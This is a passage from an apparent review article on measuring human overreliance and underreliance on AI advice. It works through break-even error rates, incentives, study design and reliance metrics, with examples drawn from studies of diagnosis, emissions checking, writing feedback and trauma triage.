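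Suppose a warning leads people to reject 20 percentage points more of an AI's wrong advice and 4 points more of its right advice. If half of the advice is wrong, accuracy rises by 10 − 2 = 8 points. If 5% is wrong, accuracy falls by 3.8 − 1 = 2.8 points. The warning improves accuracy only when more than 4/24, or 16.7%, of the advice is wrong. It increases rejection of wrong advice five times as much as rejection of right advice, but when the AI is right 19 times out of 20, that ratio would have to exceed 19 for accuracy to improve.

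An average score from an experiment with many planted errors cannot show which side of the line an intervention will fall on. When half of the advice is wrong, as in the nudge trial by Qazi's group, the change in accuracy is simply half the difference between *a* and *b*. Very different interventions can therefore produce the same result:

| Extra rejection of wrong advice (*a*) | Extra rejection of right advice (*b*) | Change in accuracy if 50% of advice is wrong | Change in accuracy if 5% is wrong | Break-even error rate |
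|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 0 points | +8 points | +0.8 points | None: never harmful |
| 20 points | 4 points | +8 points | −2.8 points | 16.7% |
| 30 points | 14 points | +8 points | −11.8 points | 31.8% |

If researchers report *a* and *b* separately, a hospital can work out the effect at its own error rate. The hospital would still have to measure that rate, for example by having experts check a sample of the live system's advice, as researchers in Kenya have done.

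A planted error rate of 50% also hides the harm from indiscriminate distrust. If people become equally more likely to reject right and wrong advice, the gains and losses cancel when half of the advice is wrong. At any lower error rate, accuracy falls. Schoeffer's *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* makes the related point that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong become more accurate on average by following the AI "blindly", although their judgment has not improved. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates how often people follow the AI from how well they tell when to follow it, and calculates the loss from each.

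Gains and losses of this kind can cancel out in real data. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), adding a predicted outcome to the AI's recommendation seemed to make people follow more of the recommendations, both right and wrong. The preliminary results showed no change in accuracy. A researcher who counted only the wrong recommendations people followed would have concluded that the explanations were harmful.

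The formula gives all wrong decisions equal weight, but some are often more harmful than others. If following wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, each error that the invented warning exposes counts five times, and the break-even rate drops from 16.7% to 3.8%. The warning would then be worth having at an error rate of 5%, even though it lowers accuracy. A low error rate therefore does not by itself rule out an intervention, but anyone who wants to use one at such a rate has to defend a figure for the relative harm.

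### When a rejection does not reverse the decision

Few medical decisions have only two possible answers, so a doctor who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis may settle on another wrong one, and a doctor who rejects a good treatment may choose another that works as well. We can allow for this by multiplying *a* by the share of extra rejections of wrong advice that end in a right decision, and *b* by the share of extra rejections of right advice that end in a wrong one. If only half of the extra rejections of wrong diagnoses under the invented warning lead to the right diagnosis, while every extra rejection of a right diagnosis leads to a wrong one, the gain at a 50% error rate shrinks from 8 points to 3, and the break-even error rate rises to 28.6%.

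*EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, illustrates that people can spot an AI's error without changing their own decision. The researchers planted errors in some of the AI's ratings and asked experts how much they agreed with each rating. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so they could often tell the two apart. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of instances with a planted error and 17% of instances without one. Keeping one's own rating may be the right response to a bad suggestion. But the decision is then the same as if the expert had missed the error, so a researcher who counts errors caught will overstate how much decisions improved.

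### Why a better AI calls for a new test

The error rate changes as developers replace their models. At an error rate of 20%, the hypothetical warning raises accuracy by 0.8 points. If a new model halves the error rate to 10%, the same warning lowers accuracy by 1.6 points for the same users.

People's responses may change too. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55% of the planted errors that were four points off the correct rating, but only 29% of those that were two points off. If a better model mainly eliminates the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will be harder to catch and *a* will shrink. If *a* fell from 20 to 10 points in the example, the break-even rate would rise to 28.6% just as the actual rate was falling. A hospital that updates its AI therefore needs a new estimate of the error rate, and probably of *a* and *b* as well.

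Applying an intervention only where the AI's advice is doubtful can keep it useful as the AI improves. Suppose a confidence score picks out a tenth of all cases, and 30% of the advice in this group is wrong. The hypothetical warning would raise accuracy by 3.2 points on these cases, even if the AI's overall error rate were only 5%. The benefit then depends on how well the score identifies errors. The traffic light in the Qazi trial also targets doubtful advice, so whether it can detect natural errors matters most where errors are rare.

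### The length of the series

Participants in experiments on AI advice often judge dozens of cases in one sitting. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) listed seven earlier papers, including the one by Buçinca and colleagues, that had found overreliance with series of 20 to 50 tasks. They suspected that participants had become complacent and would have over-relied less in shorter series.

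To test this, they had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, with a simple statistical model's prediction on the screen. They divided the biographies into ten blocks of five and put exactly one wrong prediction in each block, so they could track overreliance through the series. Some participants did all ten blocks in one session. Others received a link to one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. In both groups, some participants also saw highlighted words that explained the prediction.

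In three of the four groups, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or about 13 points from the first block to the last. Participants also worked faster. On the researchers' fitted line, the time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10 for those who did everything in one session without explanations.

If fatigue caused the rise, short sessions should have prevented it, but the result was unclear. Among people who worked in short sessions, overreliance rose for those who saw explanations and fell slightly for those who did not. Zhang and colleagues interpret this difference cautiously because the groups were small. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may have been just as tiring. Alternatively, people may trust an AI more the longer they use it, however their work is divided. Overreliance would then grow in real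 work too, and the rise in long experiments would reflect a real effect.

Whatever the cause, the amount of overreliance that researchers find depends on how far into the series they look. Six vignettes correspond roughly to the first block. A radiologist in a screening programme, who reads one image after another, may be closer to the tenth block, and even a long series is too short for some jobs of this kind. A family doctor who consults a chatbot twice a day may resemble neither block, because each question comes up between other kinds of work, which makes a long series unrealistic for that job.

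The experiment did not test a remedy, so it does not show whether a remedy's effect also changes along the series. Few other studies can help answer this. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers mostly measure reliance in one-off interactions and have rarely tracked it as people gain experience with a system.

### Who takes part, and what gives the advice

Raees and Papangelis started with 729 search results and kept 22 papers, most of them from 2023 to 2025, that measured objectively whether people relied on AI when they should. Seven used a simulated AI and 15 used a working one, so the common complaint that these experiments rely on fake AI applies to about a third of them. The complaint about participants applies to nearly all, since 20 of the 22 studied lay people or crowd workers. However, most of the papers came from computing venues, and the radiology and diagnosis experiments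 described earlier mostly recruited clinicians or medical students.

Lay participants may lack the knowledge to tell good advice from bad. Someone who cannot read a mammogram can respond to a warning only by trusting the AI less in general, so *a* and *b* rise together. A radiologist can look again and may find a reason to reject one suggestion and keep another. An experiment with crowd workers may therefore underestimate how much an intervention would help professionals, but it may also overestimate the benefit if professionals already check the advice and have less to gain.

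The way researchers measure reliance can also change it. In 20 of the 22 papers, at least one experiment had participants record their own decision before they saw the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested this same procedure, "update", as a cognitive forcing function. If ordinary users see the advice together with the case, participants who decide first are already receiving an intervention that those users do not get, which leaves less overreliance for any further intervention to correct.

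Thirteen of these papers reported a specific measure of overreliance, but only eight reported one of underreliance. Some of the others used measures that combine a person's first answer with the final one and can reveal both errors. If a paper reports only overreliance, readers cannot calculate *b* or the benefit at a realistic error rate.

### Stakes and effort

Researchers often use money as a substitute for real consequences. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Of these, 36 used or varied incentives for a stated purpose, mostly to make the experiment more realistic. Researchers usually set the amounts by rule of thumb, and only 12 of the papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results. The few studies that deliberately varied the pay had mixed results. One found that rewards affected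 overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake made no difference to people's trust in a model.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, offer a theory of why stakes should matter. They consider someone who knows exactly how accurate they and the AI are. A right decision earns this person a reward γ, a wrong one brings a penalty β, and working out the answer unaided takes effort worth λ. Accepting the AI's advice pays whenever:

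AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − λ / (γ + β)

If the reward and the penalty are 5 units each and the effort costs 1 unit, the last term is 0.1. It then makes sense to accept advice from an AI up to 10 percentage points less accurate than oneself, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. If the stakes are ten times as high, the margin shrinks to one percentage point. On this theory, an experiment with pennies at stake should produce more overreliance than decisions about patients, unless work pressure makes effort proportionately more burdensome too. The theory also implies that some overreliance is a rational response to the stakes and effort involved in people's work, so teaching them about bias would not remove it.

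The theory suggests paying people a bonus when they reach the right answer themselves. The bonus cancels the margin if it equals the cost of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right. In the example, the bonus would be 1.25 units for someone who is right 80% of the time.

Holstein and colleagues tested three pay schemes on 180 crowd workers, who had five minutes to identify what was in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants either accepted the AI's label or solved the task themselves. One group earned six pence for every right answer. A second earned three pence, plus a flat bonus of three pence if they had solved the task themselves. The third also earned three pence, plus a targeted bonus of six pence if they had solved the task themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

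Participants without a bonus accepted the AI's label for 50.5% of the photographs. This fell to 13.0% with the flat bonus and 19.9% with the targeted one, and both drops are large enough to be convincing. Accuracy barely moved, from 64.3% without a bonus to 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. The researchers report both changes in accuracy as statistically significant, but they may be noise, because each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is ordinarily far too small to detect with 60 people in a group.

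Part of the fall was also only apparent, because some participants chose to solve the task, entered the label the AI had just shown them, and collected the bonus. Answers that matched the AI's in this way, whether copied or by coincidence, were more common with the flat bonus (45.4%) than without one (17.3%). A measure that counts clicks on "accept" classifies these people as independent, even though they may have relied on the AI completely.

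With the targeted bonus, participants were 57.3% accurate on photographs that people generally judge better than the AI, compared with 49.9% without a bonus. But they also accepted fewer of the AI's labels on photographs that the AI judged better than people (52.3% compared with 73.4%), got through fewer photographs and reported more mental strain.

A much larger experiment found no benefit from a bonus. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowd workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them by hand, modelling the errors on those language models had made in earlier work. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they flagged an error, while the rest only had to flag it. Separately, the researchers offered half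 of all participants 75 pence if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

People who had to type a correction missed more of the errors but wrongly flagged fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task. The bonus had no meaningful effect on any measure.

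The two experiments had consistent results on effort. Rejecting the AI takes more effort when people have to type a correction, and they rejected it less often, as the theory predicts. The results on pay differed, largely because of the experiments' designs. Holstein's team paid people per photograph for the behaviour it was measuring. Beck's team offered a single prize for overall accuracy, which gave people little reason to check any particular figure, especially if they didn't expect to finish in the top tenth.

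The tasks also differed in what extra effort could achieve. Beck and colleagues' participants corrected 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the accounting rules, and a bonus can't give people that knowledge during the task. The contrast between the experiments almost disappears when we compare accuracy instead of behaviour, because redesigned pay greatly changed how people used the AI but improved their decisions by a point at most. Neither experiment shows what happens when the stakes are a patient's health or a professional's reputation, which affect people differently from a few pence.

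The conclusions of the emissions experiment also depend heavily on the error rate. The researchers scored the last seven tables, and in four of them the AI's figure was wrong. Participants with a negative attitude to AI were the most accurate, but they also flagged more correct figures as errors. If only one figure in twenty had been wrong, they could easily have been the least accurate. Similarly, the typing requirement would have raised accuracy at a low error rate if people had responded in the same way, because most of the flags it discouraged would have been mistaken. It looks like a bad design only if the aim is to catch errors. This estimate rests on only three correct figures, and one of those was in a confusing table where only 21% of participants recognized that the AI was right.

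### What else people know, and how much time they have

A vignette usually contains all the facts its participants will ever have. A doctor on a ward can question the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague, and so has more ways to discover that a recommendation is wrong. But the extra information can also lead the doctor to overrule a right recommendation, for instance because of a striking but irrelevant detail. It could therefore raise both *a* and *b*. In addition, researchers who plant an error in a vignette write the text around it. If they include a finding that contradicts the AI's diagnosis, a careful reader can catch the mistake, but real records may contain no such clue.

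Time pressure can also make a debiasing intervention either more or less useful. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists it among the factors that shape reliance, and cites research linking harder tasks to stronger overreliance. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people anchored more on an AI's answer when they had less time. Doctors on a busy ward may therefore over-rely on AI more than doctors in a vignette session, leaving more for an intervention to correct. But a nudge that prompts doctors to reconsider a case can only help if they have time to do so. Doctors in the first Qazi trial had more than 12 minutes per case on average, enough to reconsider a diagnosis and look something up.

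### Building realistic conditions into a vignette study

Researchers who favour vignettes can answer part of this criticism by planting fewer errors. Zhang's team made one prediction in five wrong, close to their model's actual error rate, but others could use an error rate of 5%. Each participant would then need 20 cases, on average, to see one error, and vignettes would lose much of the efficiency that makes them attractive.

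A less demanding option is to keep the high error rate, estimate *a* and *b* separately, and use the formula to predict the effect at a lower rate. This works only if the AI's error rate doesn't change how people respond to each piece of advice. People who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. Beck and colleagues provide some evidence against this concern. They made the AI's first three figures either all right or all wrong, and found no meaningful difference in how participants handled the next seven. But ten tables give people far less experience than a year with a reliable system, so the assumption needs testing over a longer period.

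Other conditions are also open to improvement, but not all of them:

| Condition | What a better vignette study can do | What it cannot reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Advice error rate | Plant errors at the real rate, or recalculate the effect for that rate | Expectations formed over months of reliable advice |
| Length of the series | Match the number of cases in a normal shift | Other work between the cases |
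| Type of AI | Use a working system's own errors | Later changes to the model |
| Participants | Recruit the professionals who will use the system | Those who would never volunteer for a study |
| Stakes | Pay for accuracy on each case | Harm to a real person, or blame for it |
| Other knowledge | Provide full records and let participants request tests | The patient in the room |
| Time | Set a realistic limit and add interruptions | A queue of people who are actually waiting |
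| Novelty | Invite participants back for repeated sessions | Daily use over months |

A realistic error rate thus answers the objection that is easiest to quantify. It doesn't address stakes, knowledge from outside the written case, or habituation, any of which could change *a* and *b* themselves. A trial on real decisions leaves all of these conditions as they are, but its researchers can calculate *a* and *b* only after someone has judged each recommendation.

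## The case for measuring decision quality instead of bias

Researchers who test interventions on vignettes and those who insist on real decisions mostly share the goal of getting people to follow wrong AI advice less often. Some critics question that goal. People can have good reasons to follow advice that turns out to be wrong, so doing so is not necessarily a bias. An intervention can also make people agree with an AI less often without improving their decisions. These critics think researchers should judge an intervention by the quality of all the decisions people make with it, whether the test uses vignettes or real decisions.

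### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Researchers often say that people "anchor" on an AI's answer, but Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that AI advice differs from the anchor in the classic experiment because it usually contains information. In that experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 guessed 25%, and people who saw 65 guessed 45%. The wheel had nothing to do with the question, so any influence it had was a mistake. Collins compares AI advice to a prior, the belief a person starts with and revises as evidence comes in. Someone who gives weight to a good prior is reasoning well, even when it turns out to be wrong.

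Collins's main example is a 2022 paper by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, who attributed people's errors to "anchoring bias". Crowd workers saw an AI's prediction while predicting whether students would pass a class. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose the training examples to match, but in the main task of the second experiment its accuracy was only about 60%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its predictions did worse than people who worked alone. Collins replies that they could have avoided doing worse only by ignoring predictions they had every reason to believe.

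A short calculation supports him. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time alone and the AI's mistakes are independent of the worker's. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the AI is 85% accurate, the chance that it is the AI is:

(0.85 × 0.40) / (0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60) = 0.34 / 0.43 ≈ 79%

If the AI is only 60% accurate, the chance is 50%, so neither choice is better for the worker. The workers' behaviour therefore made sense given what the researchers had told them. They needed the correct accuracy figure more than they needed debiasing.

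Rastogi and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors, for example by giving people more time when the AI was unsure. Collins observes that whenever people followed wrong advice less often, they also followed right advice less often, so overall accuracy hardly changed. This is the trade-off behind the break-even error rate. He judged the pattern by eye from a published chart, so it is approximate.

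Collins goes further and argues that people usually follow AI advice too little. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, except on creative tasks. He also reanalysed data from an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people could alter a statistical model's forecasts. Those who could adjust each forecast slightly did about as well as the unaltered model, while those who could overrule it on ten forecasts did worse. But a team that does worse than its AI may have rejected about the right amount of advice in the wrong cases, and it would then gain more from better choosing which advice to reject than from deferring more often.

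### What the effect of a pause means

In a 2022 blog post about cognitive forcing functions, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman wrote that she was at first disappointed by reports that merely interrupting people could improve their decisions. If a pause prevents a mistake, the person was probably not deliberating, and researchers were wrong to assume otherwise. She suspects that the harder problems involve people who think carefully but start from mistaken beliefs, which a pause gives them no reason to change.

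Hullman still thinks the effect of forcing functions may be large compared with the alternatives, and that researchers should say so plainly when an interruption, not a sophisticated explanation, produced most of the improvement. In a comment below the post, someone who appears to be Hullman suggests using the effect of a forcing function as a baseline for more complicated interventions. Suppose an explanation people must click through raises accuracy by five points, and an equally long pause with no explanation raises it by four. The content of the explanation then adds only one point. Without a group that gets the plain pause, researchers would credit the explanation with all five. Buçinca and colleagues came close to including such a group with their 30-second wait, although it came before the AI's suggestion instead of after it.

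### Advice that the evidence contradicts

People who study automation bias can accept that following an AI is often sensible. They worry that people also follow it when evidence in front of them contradicts it, as the nurse at the dispensing cabinet did. Even someone with good reason to expect the AI to be right should revise that expectation when they see such evidence.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) reports how often people abandon a correct judgment. The researchers showed 259 Swedish doctors and medical students 21 photographs of children's eardrums, each for 30 seconds. Participants decided whether the ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had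 made up the probabilities so that the diagnosis rated most probable was right for 18 photographs and wrong for three.

When a participant's first diagnosis was right and the AI then suggested a wrong one, the participant ended with a wrong diagnosis in 174 of 322 instances (54%). Some might have changed their minds on a second look anyway, but when the AI agreed with a right first diagnosis, participants switched to a wrong one in only 284 of 3,132 instances (9%). This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the wrong advice, because the three photographs with wrong AI suggestions were harder than the rest and because the AI's agreement may have steadied people who were wavering, but a gap of 45 percentage points is still hard to dismiss.

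The same data also support Collins. In 1,852 instances, either the participant's first diagnosis or the AI's was right, but not both. Someone who always sided with the AI would have been right in 1,530 of them (83%), whereas the participants ended up right in only half. They kept a wrong diagnosis despite right advice 746 times, more than four times as often as they gave up a right diagnosis after wrong advice. However, nobody had told them how accurate the AI was, so they had little basis for always deferring to it.

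To tell whether bias caused the 174 lost diagnoses, we would need to know how clearly each photograph supported the right answer. The counts don't include this information, and neither do most measures of reliance.

### The main measures of reliance

The simplest measures are the error rates for each kind of advice:

overreliance rate = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

underreliance rate = right advice rejected / all right advice

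These don't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Max Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures in 2023 that start from the person's first answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions, which in words are:

relative AI reliance = cases that end right / all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

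relative self-reliance = cases that end right / all cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Higher is better for both values. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the two values together result in the person and the AI doing better than either would alone. An intervention can improve one value and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide, ranging from almost zero to about 33 points for the gain and about 25 points for the loss.

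Both measures leave out cases in which the first answer matched the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that these cases don't clearly show whether the person relied on the AI. But they still affect accuracy. In the eardrum study, participants changed 284 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after correct advice, and neither measure counts these changes.

Hedman and colleagues used a third set of measures, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues developed to study how far a technology dominates its users:

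technological impact = error rate without AI / error rate with AI

automation bias = right first answers lost after wrong advice / right first answers kept after wrong advice

detrimental algorithmic aversion = wrong first answers kept after right advice / wrong first answers corrected after right advice

In the eardrum study, the automation bias ratio was 174/148, or about 1.2, and the aversion ratio was 746/784, or about 0.95. These ratios contain the same information as Schemmer's measures, relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, which were 46% and 51% in this study. If *S* is relative self-reliance, the automation bias ratio is (1 − *S*) / *S*. The same formula applied to relative AI reliance gives the aversion ratio.

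The ratios are easier to misread, however. Hedman and colleagues interpret values above 1 as a sign that the AI misleads people, but at a value of 1, people already lose half of their right answers. Participants with at least 11 years of experience had a ratio of 0.9, and the researchers concluded that incorrect suggestions had not misled them. Yet that ratio means they lost about 47% of their right diagnoses when the AI disagreed. On the three photographs with wrong advice, their accuracy fell from 56% to 36%.

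Measures with the same name can also differ. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as the number of correct initial answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by all cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. That denominator includes cases where the AI was right, so the result can be far lower than the share of wrong advice people followed. Of the 22 papers they reviewed, ten took the approach behind the simple error rates, ten used Schemmer's and two used Cabitza's. These differences make results hard to compare.

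### One hundred decisions

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge from accuracy. Suppose two groups make the same 100 yes-or-no decisions and give the same first answers, 70 of which are right. The AI's advice is right in 90 cases. One group sees only the advice, and the other also sees a warning that the AI can be wrong.

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Right at the end, no warning | Right at the end, with warning |
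|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **86** | **84** |

The warning saves three decisions in which the AI was wrong and spoils five in which it was right. The measures describe this result very differently:

| Measure | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 94% | 86% |
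| Overreliance rate | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Underreliance rate | 5/90 = 5.6% | 10/90 = 11.1% |
| Relative self-reliance | 1/5 = 20% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Relative AI reliance | 20/25 = 80% | 15/25 = 60% |
| Automation bias ratio | 4/1 = 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Aversion ratio | 5/20 = 0.25 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| Technological impact | 30/14 = 2.1 | 30/16 = 1.9 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 84% |

A researcher who reported only overreliance would say that the warning cut it by a third. The automation bias ratio would show an even larger improvement, falling to a sixteenth of its former value. Reporting both of Schemmer's measures helps, but averaging them would not. Their average rises from 50% to 70% even though accuracy falls, because the five cases behind relative self-reliance count as much as the 25 behind relative AI reliance.

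A combined score can also rise without people getting better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised a score for "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

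### Too many rejections or the wrong ones

Accuracy shows that the invented warning did harm, but not whether people rejected too much advice or the wrong advice. To distinguish the two, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Ziyang Guo, Hullman and colleagues, compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same cases and has the same information.

Suppose that, in the 30 invented cases where the first answer and the AI's advice differ, the case file contains a clear finding against the advice in the five cases where the AI is wrong and in none of the other 25. A rational decision-maker would reject the advice in those five cases and accept it in the other 25, which gives 95 right decisions out of 100. The other five decisions would still be wrong, because the person and the AI make the same mistake and nothing in the file reveals it.

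The next comparison uses a hypothetical person who reads every file perfectly but must reject the advice exactly as often as the real people did. Without the warning, people rejected it in six of the 30 cases. The perfect reader would reject the AI's five errors and one correct piece of advice, ending with 94 right decisions. With the warning, people rejected it 14 times, so even a perfect reader would have to reject correct advice nine times and would end with 86 right decisions.

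| | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Rational decision-maker | 95 | 95 |
| Perfect reader with the same number of rejections | 94 | 86 |
| Actual right decisions | 86 | 84 |
| Loss from rejecting too often or too seldom | 1 | 9 |
| Loss from rejecting in the wrong cases | 8 | 2 |

People who didn't see the warning rejected the advice about as often as they should have, but mostly in the wrong cases, so they need help reading the files. People who saw the warning caught nearly all the detectable errors but also rejected far too much good advice, so they need to know how accurate the AI is. Both groups would have done better to accept all of the advice, which would have given 90 right decisions.

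Under this framework, the argument about the eardrum study depends on whether a rational reader of the photographs would have kept the right diagnosis despite the AI's advice. If so, the people who gave it up misread the evidence, but if the photographs were too ambiguous, they had reason to defer. To calculate this, researchers must specify what information each case contains and how strongly it points to the right answer. They can do this for cases they built, but a real patient's record is much harder to describe this way. The benchmark also doesn't account for effort, so some of the loss may reflect a sensible decision not to spend ten minutes on a minor question.

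### When some mistakes matter more

Like the break-even formula, accuracy counts every mistake equally, so it can rank interventions wrongly. The harm from a mistake usually depends on what happens to the patient, not on whether the AI suggested it. Suppose the 100 decisions are about whether to treat a disease. A wrong decision either leaves a sick patient untreated or treats a healthy one. The next table divides the mistakes from the example into these two kinds and adds a second intervention, a display of the AI's confidence.

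| | Sick patients untreated | Healthy patients treated | All mistakes | Cost if an untreated patient counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 6 | 8 | 14 | 38 |
| Warning | 3 | 13 | 16 | 28 |
| Confidence display | 5 | 7 | 12 | 32 |

If all mistakes are equally bad, the confidence display is best and the warning is worst. If leaving a sick patient untreated is five times as bad as treating a healthy one, the warning is best and the display comes second. The two interventions tie at three times as bad, since 3 × 3 + 13 and 5 × 3 + 7 both equal 22. A researcher who chooses the weight after seeing the results can therefore choose which intervention comes out best. To prevent this, researchers can fix the weight beforehand or report the two kinds of mistake separately so each hospital can apply its own weight.

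The eardrum study illustrates the problem. Hedman and colleagues were concerned that doctors diagnose acute infections too often and prescribe unnecessary antibiotics. With the AI, participants' overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. But among photographs that did not show an acute infection, the share that participants mistook for one fell only from 18% to 16%. The share of acute infections they correctly identified (sensitivity) rose more, from 77% to 86%. A health service that mainly wants to reduce antibiotic use would therefore value the AI much less than the overall figure suggests.

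### Why people's own reports are not enough

Questionnaire answers are much easier to collect than verified decisions. Most of the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used questionnaires alongside measures of behaviour, asking people how much they trusted the AI or how confident they felt. The answers can help researchers learn whether people will tolerate an intervention, but they are a poor guide to whether it works.

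Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions in AI-assisted writing. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five tasks, such as summarizing a news article or reorganizing the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, which carried over into the draft. One group worked without a forcing function. A second had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and a third had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A fourth group did both exercises. The researchers checked whether each person's written feedback identified the mistake, or correctly found none.

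People who did both exercises rated them as more helpful than people who did only one, so someone choosing a design by those ratings would have picked the combined exercise. But people who did both did not miss significantly fewer mistakes than any other group. Self-rated critical thinking did not differ significantly among the four groups, even though people who looked for assumptions missed significantly fewer mistakes than people who imagined a step failing, so those ratings would not have helped someone choose a design either.

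How often people change their minds is not a reliable measure of decision quality either. The assumptions exercise led more people to revise their rating of the draft's readiness than no exercise did. But Ghosh and colleagues note that groups in which more people revised their ratings were not always more accurate. A reviewer can reconsider a sound draft and wrongly reject it.

The experiment is less clear about whether the assumptions exercise works. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it reduced overreliance most effectively, but in the direct comparisons it was not significantly better than no exercise. In a statistical model that adjusts for participants' traits, the assumptions group had the lowest accuracy, at 33%, compared with 52% for the group without an exercise. The model also shows higher accuracy on drafts that contained mistakes, while the raw scores show the opposite. One possible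 explanation is that the researchers accidentally swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. In that case, 33% and 52% would be error rates and the exercise would have helped considerably, but readers would need the underlying counts to check this.

Confidence can also hold steady while accuracy falls, which is more dangerous. In the eardrum study, participants' accuracy on the three photographs with wrong advice fell from 41% to 25%, but their average confidence stayed at 3.2 on a six-point scale. Across all the photographs, average confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.2, so a hospital that asked only about confidence would have seen an improvement and missed the new mistakes.

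Trust is an even less direct measure of accuracy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's self-reported reliance on an AI with how often they actually agreed with its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so self-reports explained only about 18% of the variation in agreement. Agreement, in turn, can't be used to judge accuracy without knowing when the AI was right. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may highly trust a system just because it tends to share their opinions.

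### The least a study should report

If a study of yes-or-no decisions reports eight counts for each group, readers can calculate the intervention's effect on decision quality. Each count is the number of decisions with a particular combination of right answer, AI advice and final human decision, each of which can be yes or no. Decisions with more than two possible answers require more counts, but the method is the same.

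Readers can use these counts to calculate accuracy, the advice error rate, overreliance and underreliance. They can also separate missed problems from false alarms, weight each by how serious they consider it, and estimate the effect at a different advice error rate. Percentages for overreliance and underreliance alone don't show how often the AI was wrong or which kind of mistake people made. However, the table requires a right answer for every case, including those from live work.

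The answers people give before seeing the AI's advice are useful for studying how the advice changes their minds, and Schemmer's measures and two of Cabitza's ratios depend on these first answers. But researchers can compare the final decisions of two randomly assigned groups without collecting first answers, and asking for them may change how people use the advice. Researchers need a group without AI only if they also want to know whether people would do better without the system.

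Hedman and colleagues published a table of this kind, with eight counts based on the first diagnosis, the advice and the final diagnosis. Readers can use it to check the paper's main result, and the figures don't match. The counts imply that participants were right 70% of the time with the AI, not 75%, which would reduce the technological impact from 1.4 to 1.2. But the table records only whether each diagnosis was right or wrong and doesn't separate the three conditions, so readers can't tell how many of the mistakes would have led to unnecessary antibiotics.

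## Whether debiasing that works in simulation changes real decisions

A debiasing intervention that improves decisions on constructed cases may help less with real ones, or not at all. Researchers can check this by testing the same intervention in both settings. A group led by Deepika Mohan, a trauma surgeon at the University of Pittsburgh, has done this over about ten years with *Night Shift*, a video game for emergency physicians.

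The game is meant to correct physicians' own judgment and does not involve AI, whereas a remedy for automation bias has to change how people respond to advice. The programme is therefore only indirect evidence about AI-assisted decisions, as is the research on training, nudges and surveys that fills some of its gaps.

### The game and its first tests

American guidelines tell physicians at ordinary hospitals to transfer severely injured patients to a trauma centre, which has the staff and equipment to treat them. Keeping such a patient is called undertriage, and transferring someone with only minor injuries is called overtriage. Despite decades of courses and guidelines, the undertriage rate is still roughly 50–80%, according to *Using a theory-based, customized video game as an educational tool* (Mohan, Angus and colleagues, 2024), the protocol for their largest trial.

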